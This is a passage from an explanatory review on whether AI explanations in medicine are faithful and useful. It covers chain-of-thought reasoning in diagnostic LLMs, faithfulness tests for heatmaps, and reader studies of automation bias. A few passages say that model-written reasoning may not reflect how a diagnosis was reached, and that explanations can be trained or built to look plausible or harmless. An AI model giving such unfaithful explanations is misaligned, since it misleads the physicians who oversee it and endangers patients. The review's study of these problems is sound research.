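| 304 difficult published cases | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with textbooks and internet searches |
| US emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The comparison physicians were generalists, but specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) says that the results also depend heavily on the underlying language model. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

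The visible steps show which tests the system ordered and what information it had at the time. A physician can see, for example, that it ordered a biopsy before a cheaper blood test, and ask whether that was sensible. This record of actions is more informative than a diagnosis alone.

The panel's debate is harder to interpret. High accuracy doesn't show that an objection from one simulated expert changed the diagnosis, or that the system ordered a biopsy for the reason it stated. If the same language model plays every expert, their agreement isn't independent confirmation either. Researchers could test the debate by deleting an objection or reversing a test result, then running the rest of the case again.

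### A fragile gain or a persuasive story

A group at Massachusetts General Hospital argues in *The AI Black Box* (2025) that written reasoning makes language models more transparent, but that this gain could disappear. Reasoning that a model writes out of habit is less stable than reasoning it needs to write to solve a problem. Even the necessary kind could vanish if developers build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, or train them to produce explanations that merely sound logical. The group also warns that each explanation might look appropriate while recommendations across many patients vary with insurance status, so it wants hospitals to monitor results across whole patient populations.

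Lack and colleagues think physicians may mistake persuasive text for an explanation. They would discourage people from asking models for reasons, though they accept that chains of thought may improve accuracy. They add that a physician might not reject a wrong answer even if its explanation is faithful.

The evidence fits the MGH distinction fairly well. Models relied on their written steps when a task required them, but Xu and colleagues' exam questions mostly did not require them. It is uncertain which kind of reasoning a long, difficult diagnosis involves. Until somebody tests this for a particular model, physicians should not treat its chain of thought as a record of how it reached the diagnosis.

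Written reasons are still worth having because they give people something to check. For example, DeepSeek R1 was 93% accurate, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* examined its reasoning on the questions it missed to find where it had gone wrong.

### What a physician can check

*OpenMedReason* (2026) divides medical reasoning into observations, general medical knowledge, and inferences about the case. A physician can check each separately. Suppose a model recommends a scan for a 72-year-old woman who might have a pulmonary embolism but is not at high risk. It writes that her D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, is 650, above the threshold of 500.

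| Part of the explanation | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her D-dimer is 650 | The laboratory record | Correct |
| The threshold is 500 | The current guideline | Many guidelines use ten times the patient's age, here 720 |
| She therefore needs a scan | Whether this follows from the corrected facts | It does not, because 650 is below 720 |

The physician should open the guideline even if the model cites it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they offer little support. She should be just as careful when she agrees with the diagnosis, because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people can scrutinize the reasoning less when they agree.

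Software can do some of this checking. When the automated judge in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* marked reasoning correct, experts agreed about 85% of the time. One of the judge's mistakes was to credit a tentative idea that the model later rejected.

These checks can show whether the stated reasons justify the diagnosis, but not whether they produced it. The physician should also check the patient's record for important findings that the explanation leaves out. If one could change her decision, she can start a new session without giving her own opinion, run the case with and without that finding, and compare the answers.

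## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

Developers often show explanations without testing whether they are faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of 490 deep learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that pathology researchers widely use heatmaps for whole tissue slides to check models but have barely investigated whether the heatmaps are valid.

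The tests below are in the order a developer would run them. The first requires access to the model's weights. A hospital can run most of the others if the software accepts altered images and returns a new output and explanation for each.

### Randomise the weights

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random numbers. The tester replaces them one layer at a time, usually starting with the last layer and working backwards, and makes a new heatmap at each stage. The heatmap method fails the test if the heatmap stays much the same.

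Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 and found that several widely used methods failed it. Their heatmaps seemed to depend mostly on edges and textures in the image. On a chest X-ray, such a heatmap might trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and so look anatomically sensible even though the randomised network contained no information about disease.

Grad-CAM passed the test in a recent study of chest X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on X-rays from the NIH. They tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. After they randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new heatmaps, which would be 1 for identical heatmaps, averaged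 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

Passing is a minimum requirement. It shows that the heatmap depends on what the network learned, but the heatmap could still highlight the wrong regions.

### Delete the highlighted region

If a network relies on the region that a heatmap highlights, removing that region should lower the network's output more than removing a random region of the same size. Suppose a network estimates an 80% risk of pneumonia. If the estimate falls to 78% without the highlighted region and to 77% without a random one, the heatmap has failed this test for this patient.

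If both lungs contain an infiltrate and either infiltrate is enough for the diagnosis, removing one from the image may barely change the output even though the network uses both. Testers should therefore remove progressively more of the image and average the results over many patients.

They also have to decide what to put in place of the missing region. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this choice on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed 5% of each scan at a time, starting with the patches the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the network's confidence at each step. The scores below summarise that confidence over the whole process, so a lower score means a more faithful heatmap.

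| Replacement for the removed patches | Grad-CAM's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| None (the network ignores the patches) | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM looked hardly better than guessing when black replaced the removed patches, but clearly better when the network ignored them. This is probably because the black was darker than anything in the real scans, so it disrupted the network wherever it appeared. A developer who tested only with black patches could have rejected a useful method, so a report of a deletion test should say what replaced the removed patches and compare the results with removing patches at random.

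The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and the researchers tested only one design. Their ranking of explanation methods may therefore not hold for better networks, but the warning about replacements probably applies more widely.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) describes a gentler version of the pixel-removal test for mammograms. The program fills in the removed pixels using values from their neighbours, so the result looks more like ordinary tissue. It removes the most highlighted pixels first in one run and the least highlighted first in another. The model's output falls more in the first run if the heatmap is faithful, but doesn't differ between runs if the heatmap is uninformative.

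### Repeat the explanation

The next step is to explain the same output several times and check that the explanations agree. LIME often fails this test because it samples randomly, so two runs on the same tissue can highlight different groups of cells. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues found that LIME's default settings did not produce stable explanations of pathology images, and used the outlines of cell nuclei to make it more reliable.

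Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so little can be learned from repeating it on the same image. A tester can instead shift the image by a few pixels or brighten it slightly. If the network's output stays the same but the highlighted region moves from one lung to the other, a physician should not rely on the region's location. Poolpol and colleagues cite research showing that changes too small for people to see can alter a heatmap.

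An explanation can be stable without being faithful, since a heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. People can also deliberately make explanations look harmless, so a hospital should run these tests on its own cases, not only on examples chosen by the seller.

### Compare methods on the same case

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compares five ways of making heatmaps for networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. The methods include GradCAM++, which refines Grad-CAM by weighting each cell of a feature map separately, and two versions of LIME that divide the image differently.

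The study measured the overlap between each heatmap and pathologists' outlines of the tumour as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered together. It also measured faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels and averaging the resulting drop in the predicted probability of cancer.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists, best network | Average drop in probability, three networks |
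|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three divisions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

GradCAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, but SHAP was the most faithful to the model. A hospital that chose a method by asking pathologists which heatmaps looked right might therefore pick the less faithful GradCAM++. However, the gap in faithfulness is small, and the program replaced removed pixels with the image's average colour. Using this fixed value may distort the results, as using black did in the MRI study.

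The regions the methods highlighted overlapped only partly. If the two regions in each pair were equal in size, the shared part would range from 52% of each region for Grad-CAM and the square-grid LIME to 71% for GradCAM++ and the averaged LIME. Costa da Silva considers the three closest methods convergent and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of them highlight.

Agreement between explanation methods is a reasonable way to choose regions for a closer look, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Two methods may agree because both respond to the same sharp edges in the image. A developer can check this by randomising the network's weights and comparing the methods again. If they still agree, the agreement probably comes from the image and not from anything the network learned.

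Disagreement between explanation methods does not show which one is wrong, because the methods define importance differently. Which methods disagree can also depend on the network. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's heatmaps concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar results on the convolutional network, with LIME as the outlier, while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well on the transformer, with Grad-CAM as the outlier.

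When one explanation method highlights a mass and another highlights the edge of the image, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises physicians to look at the validation data, report the discrepancy to the seller or the hospital's informatics team, and judge the case without relying on either heatmap.

### Compare the heatmap with experts' outlines

Researchers often check whether the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside the area that experts have marked as diseased. In studies of chest X-rays, Arun and colleagues (2021) found that common heatmap methods failed tests of trustworthiness such as repeatability, and Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that heatmaps located disease less accurately than radiologists did.

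The newer results are similar. For 520 findings on Stanford X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The points radiologists marked as most representative fell inside it 88.8% of the time. Results also varied greatly between findings. The convolutional network's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart, a much bigger target, 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the NIH, but hit thickening of the lining around the lungs only 5.3% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi. In the mammography study where Grad-CAM scored 0.41, two of its variants scored only 0.30 and 0.35.

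A heatmap that misses the diseased area may still be faithful to the model. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap should highlight the marker rather than the lung.

| | Heatmap is faithful | Heatmap is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the lesion | It highlights the lesion | It may highlight something else, and the method is at fault |
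| Network uses a shortcut | It highlights the shortcut, and the network is at fault | It may highlight the lesion and falsely reassure the physician |

The worst case is the last one, because it looks the same as a faithful heatmap of a good network.

To tell these cases apart, testers need to check, without relying on the heatmap, whether the network uses the lesion. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the network's score with the average drop after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the predicted risk falls from 80% to 40% when the lesion is filled in, but only to an average of 78% when the other regions are, the network clearly uses the lesion, and a heatmap that leaves it out is at best incomplete. If filling in the lesion lowers the score no more than filling in the other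 regions, the network itself needs investigation.

In the chest X-ray study, much of the transformer's low score is probably due to Grad-CAM. The transformer was almost as accurate as the convolutional network at all three sites, which would be surprising if it were relying much more on shortcuts. Chapagai and colleagues also judged Grad-CAM a weak method for this transformer.

Costa da Silva found that more accurate networks had heatmaps that overlapped more with pathologists' outlines (a correlation of 0.81) and took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. But the study tested only three networks on one dataset, so the correlation is weak evidence about networks in general. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which includes chest X-rays, found no consistent benefit from larger models.

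### Five questions to ask about an explanation

A faithful explanation may not be clinically meaningful, and even if it is, it may not help anyone. Le and colleagues propose five questions for prototype networks.

| Question | What a failure looks like | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| If the network also uses other information, does switching off the prototypes change the prediction? | The prediction stays the same | Faithfulness |
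| Does removing the highlighted region lower its similarity to the prototype? | The similarity stays high | Faithfulness |
| Does removing the prototype change the prediction? | The prediction stays the same | Faithfulness |
| Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful? | It shows a text marker or a random pattern | Clinical meaning |
| Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone? | Their decisions are no better, or worse | Usefulness |

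The checklist needs only small changes for other kinds of explanation. A heatmap has no prototypes, so a deletion test can cover all the faithfulness questions.

No study in the survey answers all five questions. One team tested whether the highlighted region mattered for the similarity score by replacing the pixels the heatmap had marked as unimportant and checking whether the score changed. Another tested whether prototypes affected the prediction by adding artefacts to images and switching prototypes off. The evidence on clinical meaning is only partial for the mammography network that compares the margins of masses. Its developers checked whether heatmaps overlapped with lesions marked by experts. Overlap can show that a prototype responds to the right place, but not that it represents the right clinical sign.

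Le and colleagues advise researchers to answer as many of the questions as they can and to claim only what those answers support. A hospital can apply the same rule to a seller's claims.

### Are post-hoc explanations worth having?

Some critics think that no amount of testing can make post-hoc explanations reliable. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the model unnecessary. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that an explanation of an opaque model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The paper favors having experts verify a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead.

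Rudin's argument shows that a simple explanation can't describe everything a complicated model computes, but what it does describe can still be correct. For example, "Filling in this lesion lowers the predicted risk from 80% to 40%" is a true statement about a network, although nobody could rebuild the network from it. The deletion tests also show that faithfulness is a matter of degree and that researchers can measure it.

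Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold". As Hatherley and colleagues summarise the criticism, these explanations only rationalise a model's outputs and give users a counterfeit understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues consider it a "false hope" that current methods can support decisions about individual patients. Like Swartout, they distinguish explaining an output from justifying it.

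Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Physicians rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often don't match the mental process behind their judgements, and scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. In one study, post-hoc explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A physician who can make such predictions is better able to question the model's output and decide how much weight to give it.

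Scientists keep a simplified model because its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose. This is a good answer to the claim that approximations are worthless, but it applies only to approximations that somebody has tested. An explanation that misidentifies what the model uses will often fail at prediction too. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, supposedly because there is no money, but really because it threatens his position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but anyone who believes it is the manager's reason will wrongly expect him to agree once the money arrives. Similarly, a physician who believes that a network relied on the lung, when it relied on the scanner, will wrongly expect it to work with a different scanner.

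The comparison with colleagues is weaker because a doctor can ask a colleague what she saw in the lower lobe and why it worried her, whereas a heatmap only highlights the lobe.

The evidence is least favourable when a physician uses an explanation to confirm a single diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could identify a network's errors, using 303,768 decisions for each network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site. At the NIH, the convolutional network's heatmaps separated correct flags from false ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold, was a better guide, with an AUC of 0.646.

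When the researchers combined confidence with heatmaps and tuned the combination at the NIH, adding the heatmaps didn't meaningfully improve the detection of errors at any site, and it made detection worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Heatmaps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the NIH, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct flags. Of that network's flags in Hanoi, 57% were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would reduce this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would reduce it only to 50%.

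The study's measure was crude, because a heatmap that highlighted the wrong part of the lung would still count as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist might notice such a mistake, but the results give a hospital no reason to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

Debugging and auditing are much better uses, and even Afroogh and colleagues accept that these tools help with debugging. A developer who sees heatmaps repeatedly highlight the corner of the X-ray can swap the markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If the heatmaps were misleading, she has lost some time but harmed no patient. She can also look for patterns across thousands of cases, where one unstable explanation matters little.

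Even if an audit finds no suspicious heatmaps, the network may rely on a shortcut that the method cannot show, so the audit does not replace outside testing. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, post-hoc methods are crucial for auditing the opaque models already in use, but there is a strong case for choosing an interpretable model when one performs about as well.

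## Testing whether explanations help physicians

Researchers test whether an explanation improves diagnosis by running reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose the same kind of cases with and without a given form of help.

### Designing a reader study

In a sound reader study, clinicians diagnose some cases without AI, some with the model's output alone, and some with both the output and its explanation. Without the output-only condition, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the output itself.

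Researchers should also randomize the order of the conditions, or assign each clinician to only one condition. If everyone gets the explained version last, they may do better because of practice or worse because they are tired.

Some of the AI's advice has to be wrong, and the clinicians should not know which. If the AI were always right, clinicians would do best by always agreeing with it, and an explanation that encouraged blind trust would look like a success. Ideally, the wrong advice consists of the model's real mistakes, each shown with the explanation the software would produce for it. If researchers instead pair a wrong answer with an explanation made for a right one, the explanation may reveal the error.

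Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. They need separate scores, because an explanation may reduce one and increase the other. Recording each clinician's diagnosis before the advice appears also helps distinguish clinicians whom the AI persuaded from those who had already reached the same diagnosis.

Suppose clinicians use an AI's advice to decide whether patients have a disease. Without an explanation, they accept 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With an explanation, those rates rise to 90% and 60%. The table shows how many of 100 patients they diagnose correctly.

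| | AI right for 80 patients | AI right for 60 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation: right advice accepted | 64 | 48 |
| Without explanation: wrong advice rejected | 12 | 24 |
| Without explanation: total correct | 76 | 72 |
| With explanation: right advice accepted | 72 | 54 |
| With explanation: wrong advice rejected | 8 | 16 |
| With explanation: total correct | 80 | 70 |

The same explanation leads to four more correct diagnoses with the better model and two fewer with the worse one. It has no net effect when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. A hospital therefore can't rely on a reader study whose AI was much more accurate than the one it plans to use.

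Despite the gain of four, the number of patients misdiagnosed on the AI's advice rises from 8 to 12 with the better model. If those mistakes are mostly missed cancers, the hospital might reasonably decide against using the explanation. The arithmetic also holds only when there are two possible answers. When dozens of diseases are possible, a physician can reject wrong advice and still make the wrong diagnosis.

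### Fifty-one imaging studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. They found 51, with a median of ten clinicians, and rated 31 of them at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. Their ratings add up to 52, so they may have counted one study twice.

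The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" here means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong output.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
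| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 favourable results on decisions overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues give the example of a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were to incorrect decisions.

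Six studies are too few to settle whether explanations make AI safer, but the results are much less favourable than those for trust. In one of the two unfavourable studies, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it misclassified. Both favourable studies used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think. One presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of highlighting part of the image.

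Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better.

### What an explanation adds to a plain prediction

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), is the largest of the well-known experiments. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to decide from written cases with chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's sudden breathing failure. The clinicians saw predictions from both an ordinary model and a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the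 clinicians also saw heatmaps.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed this, in percentage points.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*From model failure to system harm* cites the 11.3-point loss as evidence that clinicians need to calibrate how much they rely on AI, and notes that the explanations did not significantly protect them. The heatmaps for the biased models often highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, so clinicians had a warning, but most of the harm remained. A faithful heatmap therefore protects patients only if the physician recognises what it shows and acts on it.

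In a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, radiologists and less experienced readers (other physicians and trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every case three times, in separate sessions and in random order: without AI, with a plain prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes this design. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 radiologists and 75 novices took part and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

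Yesil reports that correct advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. With such advice, a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right 88% of the time. The figure does not isolate the effect of the marks, because it includes whatever a plain prediction would have achieved. It also covers only cases where the AI was right, so it leaves out any harm from wrong advice.

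The evidence that marks are better than a plain prediction is more limited. Readers, especially novices, rated the marked version as slightly more useful. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. The marks did not make reading significantly faster, probably because readers took time to check them.

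*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest positive result. Radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for lung lesions, with either an AI prediction alone or a prediction and a heatmap. Those with heatmaps did 4.7 percentage points better. Because both groups saw the AI's predictions, the improvement can be attributed to the heatmaps.

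Two melanoma studies tested a system designed to explain its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence compared with AI that gave no explanations, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013).

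Explanations can therefore help, but usually less than the prediction does. Adding them raised accuracy by 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons, 1.5 points for the clinicians in Jabbour's study who used the ordinary model, and 4.7 points for the radiologists in Senoner's study.

### The same explanation, ten different readers

An average can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a prototype network that estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each estimated the age in 65 images, first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation.

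The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse. One sonographer's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience, age and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. Those who later called the explanations helpful had generally improved.

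Because the answers were numbers, the researchers judged reliance by whether the person's or the model's estimate was closer to the correct answer. Relying on the model when one's own estimate was closer counted as over-reliance, and ignoring the model when its estimate was closer counted as under-reliance. By this measure, people relied on the model appropriately 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

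The model's error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. Sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye, so the result may not apply to tasks they are trained for. But it shows why a hospital should look at each clinician's results as well as the average, since an explanation that helps five clinicians and harms five others may look harmless overall.

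### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can be strong even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
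|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats such findings as a warning sign rather than proof, because they come from single or design-limited studies. In this study, the radiologists always had a suggestion, so nobody knows how well they would have graded the same mammograms alone. Some of the 12 may have been harder to grade, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 80% to 20%.

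In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Teaching may not be enough, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI.

Showing probabilities can also make physicians less accurate. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. When the AI's confidence score was high, the clinicians trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When the score was low, they took longer and agreed with it less often. Caution after a low score is sensible, but a high score is useful only if the model is usually right when it gives one.

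In what appears to be the same experiment, Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians were less accurate with detailed explanations than with a plain diagnosis. The clinicians always saw the plain version first and the most detailed one last, so fatigue may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

AI can also make a mistake by failing to flag a cancer. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists read 60 mammograms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI missed something in 14 cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists looked at these cases less often and for less time. An explanation is of little use here because the software has no finding to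 explain and gives the radiologist no reason to look again.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested whether more explanation would help by giving radiologists right and wrong AI suggestions about mammograms with no, some or extensive supporting information. Ud Din and colleagues report that, across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty heatmap method can't explain the failure. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians didn't look at explanations any more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

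### A study in which heatmaps halved the errors

Pesapane and colleagues found the opposite in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion. In half of these cases the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and in the other half they decided first and could then revise.

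| | Plain AI | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice seen before deciding | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Changed a correct first decision to match wrong advice | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

This is a large effect, but it may not carry over to a model's real mistakes. The researchers altered the recommendation but presumably kept the heatmap from the network's original output, so a radiologist might have noticed that the heatmap barely highlighted anything despite a recommendation of high suspicion. When a network itself mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its heatmap is likely to highlight the shadow, which makes the mistake more convincing.

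Another problem is that every radiologist used the heatmaps last, on mammograms they had already read twice. A month's gap reduces the effect of memory but doesn't rule out an effect of practice. The study also included only six radiologists, all from one hospital. Its results are a good reason to run a larger study that uses the model's own errors and a random session order.

Even with heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in more than one case in six. A wrong recommendation can also affect treatment when the diagnosis is right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate, which a reader study that scored only their diagnoses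 would not have detected.

### Rejecting right advice

Worry about automation bias can distract from the opposite mistake, under-reliance. In the head CT trial, Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance and was associated with high uncertainty. Readers tended to dismiss correct advice in the cases where they needed it.

Part of the difference is due to how often the AI was right. If the advice is correct for 40 of the 50 scans and wrong for ten, readers have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. Over-reliance could do more harm in the mammography study where 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Neither result shows which mistake physicians are more prone to in general.

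Other evidence does suggest that under-reliance is common. *Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, in six settings that included knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. The advice raised accuracy by only two points. The professionals relied on it appropriately less than half the time, and ignoring good advice was the more frequent and more serious mistake.

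In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found no average improvement in performance when they gave professional radiologists AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although both may rest on the same image. A heatmap might correct this second mistake by showing that a prediction relied on a shadow the radiologist had already taken into account. It would not correct the underweighting, because it doesn't show how often the AI is right.

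Before choosing a remedy, a hospital therefore needs to know whether its physicians follow the AI too readily or ignore it. Warning them that the AI can be wrong may help in the first case and do harm in the second.

### Lay people and physicians

The most detailed comparison of people with different expertise appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two.

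The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of AI advice: a plain prediction with a confidence score, a heatmap, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after people saw the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
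| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The pattern resembles the worked example. Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. They did better overall only because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, a prediction without an explanation would be better when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The larger loss with written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four kinds were not.

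Lay people trusted written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Mismatched halves are a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have them too, which someone without training has no way of knowing.

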